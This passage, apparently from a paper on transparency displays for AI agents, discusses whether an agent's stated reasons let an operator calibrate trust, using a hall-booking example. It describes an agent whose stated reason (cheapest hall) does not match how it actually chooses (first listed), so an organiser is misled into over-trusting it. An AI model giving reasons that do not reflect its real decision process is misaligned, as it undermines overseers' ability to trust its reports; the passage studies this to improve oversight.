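A SAT display can do this by giving reasons that the operator can check without access to the model. The organiser can check the reason "the cheapest hall that seats 200" against the price list. If the reason is true and price is what matters, approving the booking is reasonable even if the agent chose the hall because it came first. The notes about assumptions in the IMPACT search mission worked similarly.

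But a reason that justifies one booking may not predict the next. If the agent simply picks the first hall listed, an organiser who believes it always looks for the lowest price might let it book 50 more halls unsupervised, and would pay too much whenever the cheapest hall was not listed first. Trust calibration therefore requires evidence that the stated reasons guide the agent's choices, which a display alone can't provide.
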